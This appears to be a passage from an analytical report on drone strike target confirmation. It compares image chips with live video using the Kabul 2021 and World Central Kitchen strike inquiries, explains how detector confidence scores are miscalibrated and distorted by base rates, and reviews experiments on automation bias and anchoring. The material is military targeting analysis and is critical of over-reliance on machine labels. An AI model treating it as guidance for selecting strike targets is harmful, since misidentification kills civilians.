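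None of the tasks required participants to report bystanders either. Participants got full credit for marking a victim correctly, regardless of who else was in the picture. This gap was easier to ignore because the scenes came from simulators or from forest with few people in it. The unrealistic accuracy of Brooks and colleagues' colour detector suggests that simulated pictures were also cleaner than real ones.

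A trial could settle the question by showing trained operators the same real footage in three formats: image chips, poor video and good video. Some objects would be civilian vehicles labelled as military, and some real targets would have people walking towards them. The researchers would count how often operators wrongly approved a target or overlooked a bystander.

Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those described above. Suppose operators wrongly approve a share *p*₁ = 0.05 of harmless objects with video and *p*₂ = 0.10 with chips. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers need about

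*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 430

judgements of harmless objects for each display. Thirty operators could provide these with about 15 each. In practice the number would be higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. That is feasible for an armed force with recorded footage and trained crews, so the lack of a published result is not due to any great technical difficulty.

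### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Comparing stills with video makes sense only if video is a reasonable standard. Official inquiries into two well-known strikes show how badly people can misjudge a target on live video.

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and for about eight hours they followed one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. They fired after he parked in the courtyard of his home.

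Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented a review of the strike in November 2021. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, together with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.

The operators correctly identified a white Corolla and men loading containers into it. The strike team believed the containers held explosives, but an investigation by *The New York Times* found that Ahmadi had been carrying water home. The team misinterpreted the activity, and a sharper picture of the containers would not have shown what was inside.

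The team missed a child who was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike. Said thought the child was easy to overlook in real time for anyone who wasn't looking for one. Another hour of video from earlier in the day would probably only have shown the team more ordinary errands that they could misinterpret. Someone assigned only to look for civilians in the last few minutes might have stopped the strike. Said recommended changes to counter confirmation bias and to improve the check for civilians.

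An image chip would have been worse here. The operator could have used it to confirm, correctly, that the vehicle was a white Corolla, but it would have shown the child only if the software had selected the right moment and cropped the image widely enough.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food aid organisation. The strikes came within minutes of each other and killed seven aid workers. The Israeli military published its findings four days later.

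According to those findings, the drone team had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were escorting. After the cars left the warehouse where the trucks had unloaded, a commander wrongly assumed that Hamas gunmen were inside them. Israeli officials told reporters that the operators also thought they saw someone carry a weapon into a car, when it was probably a bag. The cars had the organisation's logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it in the dark.

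Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's defence force, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. His August 2024 report said the convoy had armed local guards, whose presence seems to have given the impression that Hamas was there. The team may therefore have been right at first that a man on the truck had a gun, but it then drew the wrong conclusion about who he was and where he had gone.

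More video could have helped somewhat more here than in Kabul. If the team had kept the gunmen in view from the truck to the warehouse and afterwards, it might have seen that they did not leave in the three cars. A camera that showed the roof markings at night would have been better still. The aid organisation had given the Israeli military its plans in advance, but they had not reached the people directing the drone. A text message with the convoy's route and vehicles would have been more useful than any amount of video, and even a very poor link could have carried it. The military found that the strikes seriously violated its own procedures, and dismissed two officers.

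### How far do these failures count against video?

A defender of image chips could argue from these cases that video makes operators overconfident, while an operator who receives one chip knows how little evidence there is. Hours of watching may make a wrong belief harder to give up, because the team keeps finding details that fit it.

This is a fair warning against treating video as proof, but it does not mean chips are an equal substitute. Inquiries cover strikes that went wrong, and there is no comparable public count of the times when a crew saw a child on the video and held fire, so two disasters cannot show how often live video misleads. The same errors also arise with stills. An operator who sees a man with a gun in one chip and a car in the next has even less chance of learning whether he got in.

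Live video also leaves a recording, which investigators used to establish that a child had been visible in Kabul. If a drone sends a single image chip and then destroys itself in the attack, investigators may have only that chip to examine.

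## What does the confidence score tell the operator?

The operator can read "truck, 0.90" as a 90 per cent chance that the chip shows a truck only if somebody has checked the detector's scores against what was actually there in similar conditions. That check is hard to do in territory that an enemy holds.

### From raw outputs to a score

A detector is a neural network that produces a raw number, called a logit, for each class it could assign to a box. Many networks convert the logits *z* into scores with the softmax function,

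*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

so that all the scores are positive and add up to 1. If the logits are 4 for "truck", 1.5 for "tank" and 0 for "launcher", the score for "truck" is 54.6 / 60.1 = 0.91.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that these scores need not match the true chances, even though they look like probabilities, and that networks are often overconfident. Training pushes the score of the right class towards 1 on example pictures, and it can keep widening the gaps between logits after the network has stopped getting better at telling trucks from tanks. If the three logits double to 8, 3 and 0, the score rises to 0.99, although the picture contains no more evidence.

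Older versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, calculate the score differently. They multiply the probability that a box contains an object by the probability of the object's class. A score of 0.57 could come from 0.95 × 0.60 or 0.60 × 0.95, so the operator can't tell whether the doubt is about the object's existence or its class.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between scores and how often detections with those scores are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, gives the example of a score of 0.8 that is correct about 80 per cent of the time. A perfectly calibrated detector satisfies

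Pr(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

for every *p*. The usual measure of how far a detector falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *N* detections into *M* bins by score and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*a*ₘ − *p*ₘ|,

where bin *m* holds *n*ₘ detections with an average score of *p*ₘ, and *a*ₘ is the share of them that are correct. Here is an invented test with 200 detections:

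| Scores in bin | Detections | Average score | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 27 (54%) | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 33 (66%) | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 75 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Total | 200 | 0.825 | 135 (67.5%) | | **0.15** |

The total of 0.15 understates the problem in the top bin, where a quarter of the detections are wrong. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), an astronomy paper that uses the same formula, warns that averaging hides local errors like this.

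A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful either. If the detector had given all 200 objects a score of 0.675, its ECE would be zero, but the score wouldn't help the operator decide which chips to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that give every input the same average probability. ECE also leaves out the objects the detector missed, because they have no score (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

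Testers also have to decide what counts as correct. They usually require the detector's box and the true box to overlap by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this test works badly for people in thermal drone images. If a person fills a box of 4 by 12 pixels, a detection that is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically has an overlap of 0.30 and counts as wrong. Of the detections that failed the overlap test where no other person could cause confusion, 83.8 per cent passed a test based on the distance between the boxes. A published calibration error for small objects may therefore reflect the placement of boxes more than whether the software found a person, which is what the operator wants to know.

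### Scores in new weather and new places

Some of the clearest recent measurements of detectors come from driving. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested a camera-based detector and one that uses a laser scanner, both on ordinary recordings and on recordings with simulated disturbances at three levels of severity. It also tested recalibration, in which developers measure how accurate the detector is at each score on a separate set of test images, then adjust the scores to match.

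| Detector | Calibration error, ordinary data | Calibration error, disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, original scores | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated scores | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Laser scanner, original scores | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Laser scanner, recalibrated scores | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Recalibration still helped on the disturbed data, but the remaining error was more than twice that on ordinary data. When the researchers fitted the correction for the camera in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the error was 5.1 per cent. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes, recalibration could leave image classifiers worse calibrated than they would have been without it.

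The figures for overhead images are worse, although they come from classifiers that label whole scenes instead of finding objects. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks under simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two sets of colour images, the ECE was about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under heavy cloud it rose to 0.44 for networks trained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.25 for those trained on everyday photographs. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, but the scores stayed so high that a rule for withholding doubtful answers withheld almost none. A drone that sends only high-scoring detections uses this kind of rule.

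In thermal images, a warm road or a parked car can resemble a person. Zhang and Su cut people out of thermal drone images and pasted them into others. Moving a person from a scene where they barely stood out to one where they stood out clearly raised the confidence score by 0.15 on average, and moving a person the other way lowered it by 0.11. Both figures exclude the effect of the pasting itself, but they come from only 44 and 36 cases. Still, the same pixels could score 0.45 in one scene and 0.60 in another, and a drone with a threshold of 0.5 would report the person only in the second.

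Calibration also depends on how the software handles a thermal camera's output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, fed different versions of the temperature data to an infrared person detector, and its ECE ranged from about 0.05 to 0.142. Calibration was worst with the real temperature data, so better information about the scene did not make the scores better calibrated. Anyone who fits a new thermal camera to a drone should probably test the calibration again.

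In bad weather a detector may also stop reporting the object. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) demonstrates this with one picture of a flying drone at ten levels of simulated fog. The detector found the drone only at the lightest levels, and its confidence fell as the fog thickened. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that recalibration can correct the scores in fog while the detections still get worse.

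### High scores for objects outside the list

A detector can assign one of its listed classes to an object that belongs to none of them, as with the ambulance in the earlier example. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that the confidence score for such a label can be above the threshold.

The softmax formula helps to explain why. Suppose the list has "truck", "tank" and "launcher", and an ambulance produces logits of 3, 0 and −1. The score for "truck" is then 0.94, because the ambulance looks much more like a truck than like a tank or a launcher, and the score measures only that comparison. Detectors can usually score plain background too, but an ambulance doesn't look like an empty road either. Detectors that score each class separately avoid the comparison, but they can still give "truck" a high score if they learned to recognise trucks by features that ambulances share.

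Published examples mostly involve animals. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), standard detectors labelled a goat as a cow, and older methods labelled a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse. *UAV-DETR* (2026) is closer to military use. In its picture of two distant drones and a small bird in a cloudy mountain scene, all the YOLO detectors compared labelled the bird as a drone. This is one picture, selected to promote a rival design, so it does not show how often the mistake happens.

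Developers can add an "unknown" category, which should help with ambulances and farm machinery but isn't a complete solution. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) proposes a method for detecting unknown objects and reports that the method sometimes keeps a wrong known label or removes the detection. An ordinary calibration test won't reveal the problem if every object in the test images belongs to a listed class.

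### The same object from a different place

In *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2022), Sandino, Caccetta and colleagues flew a small drone over a field in Queensland to find a mannequin standing in for a lost person. From 16 metres up, where the mannequin covered few pixels and a tree partly hid it, the software's confidence was 19.5 per cent. It rose to 90 per cent when the drone moved to a better position 10 metres up. In a similar test with a thermal camera, confidence rose from 31.8 to 83.3 per cent.

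The mannequin was the same object throughout, so the 19.5 per cent confidence score reflected a poor view. An operator who rejected it because of that score would have missed the person they were looking for.

"Confidence" in this study is not a single-frame score, however. It is the share of recent frames in which the detector found a person:

confidence = frames with a detection / frames examined.

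A value of 90 per cent therefore means nine frames in ten, whatever score each frame received. This is arguably more useful to an operator than the score of one frame, particularly if the drone picks its highest-scoring frame to send. But a detector that keeps making the same mistake will also reach 90 per cent. On some flights, the drone recorded a victim in the wrong place because its software mistook another object, such as a parked car, for a person. This happened on two of seven flights with the mannequin near the tree, even though the drone was in a mode that made it inspect possible victims more closely.

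Getting closer does not always raise the score either. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports these scores from a newer YOLO detector:

| Distance | City | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | at least 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 3 m | at least 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 m | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 7 m | 0.76 | 0.85 |

In the forest, the score was lowest at 1 metre, and at 10 metres it was still 0.87. These distances are far shorter than in most military surveillance, but the scores show that no simple rule converts distance into confidence.

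An object's size in the image has a more consistent effect. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. On everyday photographs, one detector gave objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels an average score of 0.145, compared with 0.615 for objects larger than 96 by 96. Small objects are harder to detect, but their scores were also too low for how often the detections were right. Another detector found half of the large objects at a threshold of 0.476, but the threshold had to be lowered to 0.129 to find half of the small ones. A single threshold for the whole image will therefore tend to exclude more small objects, such as people, than large ones, such as trucks.

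The score also depends on how the request is worded. For the same objects in the same pictures, the average score fell from 0.403 with a specific term such as "a dog" to 0.194 with "an object". If a drone used this kind of detector, an operator who asked for "a vehicle" instead of "a truck" might get lower scores for the same truck.

### Why only 18 of 67 chips show a target

Even a detector with a low error rate can send mostly false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets, and its detector reports 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of everything else. The operator receives 67 chips, of which 18 (27 per cent) show targets and 49 show other objects. The detector misses the other two targets, so the operator receives no chips of them. An operator who confirmed every chip would approve 49 attacks on the wrong objects.

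If π is the share of objects that are targets, the share of chips that show one is

0.90 × π / [0.90 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π)].

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets reported | Other objects reported | Share of chips that show a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

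A military depot might resemble the bottom row, and a market town might resemble the top row. If a unit learned to trust the detector at the depot and kept trusting it in the town, it would be wrong about almost every chip there.

Individual scores have the same problem. Suppose testers calibrated a detector on pictures in which half the objects were targets, so that a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1. In an area where 20 objects in 1,000 are targets, and if targets and other objects look the same as in the test, the odds become

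9 × (20 / 980) = 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16 per cent. The chip still has a score of 0.9, because the pixels haven't changed.

This also happens outside military use. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of rocket engines, links a calibration problem to a fall in the share of faults, from 75 per cent of the calibration data to 14 per cent of a later test. The share of targets in the test data can also make results look too good. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) warns that if nearly every test image contains the target, a detector that is usually confident and right will look well calibrated.

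In principle, the ground station could use the formula above to correct the scores for each area. But that requires knowing how common targets are there, which is often what the drone was sent to find out. The false-alarm rate may also differ from 5 per cent, since farmland with many long trailers will probably produce more false alarms than a desert. Good intelligence can help. If a reliable source reports that launchers are moving along a particular road, a chip from that road deserves more trust than one with the same score from elsewhere.

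### What no score covers

Even a perfectly calibrated score for "armed person" gives only the chance that the label fits. A soldier too badly wounded to fight may score 0.95 because a rifle lies across his chest, but the law forbids attacking him.

The score on a truck also gives no information about who is standing near it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that object detectors don't estimate the probability that an area is empty. The researchers tried to derive that probability from ordinary detection scores, but a calibration that worked for areas of one size failed for other sizes. An operator who sees "truck, 0.95" and no report of people therefore has no estimate of the chance that the road beside the truck is clear.

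The score also stays the same as the image ages, unless the display is designed to adjust it. If one in fifty parked vehicles drives away each minute, a calibrated score of 0.90 for a launcher means there is about a 74 per cent chance that the launcher is still there ten minutes later (0.90 × 0.98¹⁰).

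## How does the machine's label change the operator's judgement?

In the last example, the operator receives 67 chips labelled as targets, but 49 of them show something else. The operator's job is to catch those 49. In experiments with radiologists, cadets and members of the public, wrong advice from a machine made people worse at catching such errors. The loss ranged from a few percentage points to most of their accuracy.

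### Anchoring, automation bias and justified reliance

Anchoring is the influence of a first piece of information on a later judgement. An operator who reads the label "launcher" before looking at the picture starts from that identification and needs a reason to reject it. This can happen even if the operator doesn't trust the software, and a rumour could have the same effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can occur without anchoring. An operator might look at the chip first, decide that it shows a farm trailer, and then defer to a conflicting label when it appears.

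*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the trailer. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by assuming the road is empty because the drone reported no people. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

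Military operators have both relied too heavily on automated identification and wrongly rejected it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system failed and three people died, partly because normal practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

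Following a good detector is not a bias in itself. Suppose an operator reads 70 per cent of chips correctly, whatever they show, and makes mistakes independently of the software. The operator thinks a chip doesn't show a target, but the label is "launcher". If a share *q* of all chips really show what their labels claim, the chance that the label is right after all is

0.3 × *q* / [0.3 × *q* + 0.7 × (1 − *q*)].

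If 90 per cent of labels are right, this comes to 79 per cent and the operator should accept the label. If only 27 per cent are right, as in the example, it comes to 14 per cent and the operator should reject the target.

Operators can easily get *q* wrong. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the detector in the example as 95 per cent accurate across all 1,000 objects, although most of its chips are false alarms. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews found automation helps people when it is at least about 70 per cent reliable and hinders them below that. He doubts that a single figure fits every task. It also isn't clear whether this detector meets the threshold, because it is 95 per cent accurate overall but correct on fewer than half of its chips.

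### Seeing the label before answering

The best test of anchoring comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from AI software. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Both groups received the same advice, so the experiment isolates the effect of when they saw it.

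When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. On findings where experts rarely disagree, those who saw the AI's answers first were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent). With so few participants, the 4-point loss could be due to chance.

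Some of this agreement was justified, because the AI was more accurate overall than either group. But only 52 per cent of its flags were correct, so the radiologists, like the drone operator, had to sort through many false alarms.

There was almost no anchoring on critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists accepted 67 per cent of these findings if they saw the flags first and 65 per cent if they did not. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into the critical cases, which is encouraging for target confirmation, where every case is critical. But they made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

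The radiologists who answered first were less exposed to the AI's mistakes but also made little use of its corrections. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, including about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's.

### Does experience protect people?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in X-ray screening for breast cancer. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

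*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller, similar test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI finding |
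|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but only the most experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected. Each percentage for the scans comes from 30 readings, so the result is weak evidence that experts are immune.

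The mammography figures probably overstate the harm. They compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so part of the drop from 80 to 20 per cent may be the loss of helpful advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The brain-scan study does include unaided readings, and it shows clear harm to beginners.

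Telling people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning.

The kind of experience probably matters too. A sensor operator with ten years' experience of live video may still be a beginner at judging a truck from an image 63 pixels across.

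### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a robot's advice about killing. Participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried, rate their confidence, listen to the robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot's opinions were random and disagreed with the participant half the time.

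| | First experiment, 135 people | Second experiment, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Anchoring on the robot's opinion can't explain these reversals, because the participants had already answered on their own. The robot's humanlike manner also explains little of the effect. In the second experiment, one version of the robot only displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text box, much like a class label, and people still reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed.

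People who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement was random and gave them no new information. An operator may likewise become more confident in a mistaken reading because the label matches it.

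Whether this counts as bias depends on what the participants could have known. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were correct. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better at the task, since anyone who believes that has good reason to switch to its answer.

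The only clue was how often the robot disagreed. A participant who was right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with an independent adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time in

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 32%

of trials, or about four out of 12. The robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference. Operators could have the same difficulty with a drone if nobody tells them what its weapons actually hit.

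The percentages are probably too high for an operator with a clear chip. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting, and their participants were not trained operators. The answer was also no longer visible on the screen, so participants could check the robot only against their memory. Their situation is closer to that of an operator whose chip shows a truck clearly but can't show whether the men behind it are loading rockets or flour.

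One result offers some reassurance. Participants were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. A supposed AI system or human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

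People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for those with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched after advice from a human analyst, and they did so more often than for the AI when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained.

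In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier pictures, which showed enough to work out the answer. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of trials with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

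This experiment is one of the few on automation bias with a military sample, and its result is fairly encouraging. The cadets also took the adviser's quality into account, switching in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described it as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Military training may explain the difference between the two surveys, but the study can't establish this, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between them. Cadets are also not experienced drone operators.

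The study may overstate how often people reject correct AI advice. It also reports under-reliance, with cadets "rejecting" correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the scored trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. However, cadets did 1,180 easier trials, about 519 of them (44 per cent) with AI advice, and the researchers scored 516, nearly all of them. They therefore seem to have included trials in which a cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as rejecting it.

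The same problem probably makes 8.3 and 18.2 per cent underestimates of how often people give up a correct answer, because anyone whose first answer was wrong had none to give up. Unlike the cadets, an operator who receives the label with the chip also doesn't get to answer first.

### Soldiers and radar analysts

A label can change how well people tell targets from other objects (sensitivity) or how much evidence they require before calling something a target (the criterion). These terms come from signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions.

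Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images with target recognition software of varying reliability. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also made more false alarms. Trust in the software had shifted their criterion, making them readier to mark objects as targets, but had apparently not improved their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from other objects.

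Results for soldiers on foot were more favourable. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers find and identify people in a virtual environment, with and without software that highlighted them. The software helped the soldiers detect people, especially at night, and they were better at telling friend from enemy when the person was highlighted. Jamieson told Motherboard that a tool which helps soldiers identify people is also in the interest of civilians, and these results give that claim some support.

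In some trials, the software was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a highlight gave information about who the person was. The soldiers adjusted their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call a sluggish beta. They were making too little use of the software's information, which is the opposite of automation bias.

An operator with a sluggish criterion can still approve too many false targets. If missing a target and approving a false one are equally bad, the ideal criterion is

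β = (1 − *q*) / *q*,

where *q* is again the share of chips that show a target. The operator should approve only if the picture is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from something else. For the 67 chips, β is 2.7. For the military depot and the market town in the earlier example, it is 0.06 and about 28, so an operator who moves from the depot to the town should become 500 times as strict. One who becomes only 20 times as strict has reacted sensibly and will still approve far too much.

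People can also be wary of machine advice about right and wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. A class label may not raise this doubt because it looks like a plain fact. In the drone-strike experiments, the robot only classified the picture as showing enemies or civilians, yet people changed their decision about firing in about two-thirds of disagreements with it.

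### Does a confidence score help?

Showing operators the software's confidence scores should in principle help them decide when to trust it. In a news item from the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. The mammography study didn't test this.

The veterinary experiment provides some evidence, because the radiologists saw a score for every finding, plus a red triangle if the score was 0.60 or higher. The researchers had explained that the scores might not match real frequencies. These are the shares of findings near the threshold that radiologists marked as present:

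| AI score | Red triangle | Saw the AI's answers first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.59 | No | 20% | 25% |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at the threshold at 24 percentage points for people who saw the AI's answers first and 11 for those who answered before seeing any triangle. The second group hardly changed their answers afterwards, so most of their 11-point jump must come from the X-rays themselves or from chance. That leaves about 13 points as the effect of seeing the triangle first. Scores just above and below the threshold were almost the same, so people responded much more to the category than to the number.

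A drone that reports only detections above a threshold in effect marks every chip with a red triangle. If operators behave like the radiologists, they may treat "launcher, 0.55" much like "launcher, 0.75".

A high score could also outweigh an operator's correct doubts. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* concludes that people tend to average their own judgement with the machine's. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a chip shows a launcher, and the display gives 0.90. The average is 55 per cent, just enough to turn a correct rejection into an approval. Yet where targets are rare, a score of 0.90 could mean that the real chance is only 16 per cent, as in the earlier example.

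None of these experiments compared the same labels with and without a score, so it remains unclear whether scores make people's decisions more accurate overall. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, gave trainees a numerical risk together with a written AI interpretation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the number. For aircraft identification, the researchers described in words how much testing the adviser had undergone. Among the general public, a description of extensive testing raised the rate of switching answers after AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points.

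### Why a chip may strengthen the effect

Replacing live video with image chips, labels and confidence scores probably worsens both anchoring and automation bias, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments varied how much of the scene people could see.

The operator sees the label and the picture together, as did the radiologists who showed more anchoring. But the radiologists could examine the whole X-ray, including parts where the AI had found nothing, while a chip contains only what the software selected. Even without a label, the operator knows from the chip's arrival that the software found something. An operator who suspects a mistake has little to confirm it with, because the chip doesn't show a second angle, a driver climbing out or the farmyard around the trailer.

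The way people lean on advice when they are unsure indirectly supports this. In the veterinary study, the anchoring came from findings that are hard to judge. Those who saw the AI's flag first accepted it 73 per cent of the time on these findings, compared with 64 per cent for the others. There was almost no gap on the easier findings. People identifying aircraft were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. A small, blurred chip should leave an operator unsure more often than a clear one. In the 2011 rescue-robot trial, boxes around possible victims led to more false marks, which suggests that merely pointing to an object can also mislead.

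The machine may also improve the operator's judgement by picking out the object, because an operator who doesn't have to search a moving scene can give the object full attention. This may be one reason why the soldiers were better at identifying highlighted people. A sharp chip may also show a civilian trailer so plainly that the label makes no difference. The inference is therefore much stronger for poor chips, and for questions that can't be settled from a chip, than for recognising a large vehicle in a good picture.

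### From 64 to 41 per cent

Suppose an operator accepts 95 per cent of the 18 true targets and rejects 80 per cent of the 49 false alarms. This gives 17.1 correct approvals and 9.8 wrong ones, so the operator is right in 64 per cent of approvals. If the label lowers the rejection rate to 50 per cent, the wrong approvals rise to 24.5 and the share that are right falls to 41 per cent. For a rejection rate *r*, the share is

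17.1 / [17.1 + 49 × (1 − *r*)].

| False alarms rejected | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 80% | 9.8 | 64% |
| 50% | 24.5 | 41% |
| 20% | 39.2 | 30% |

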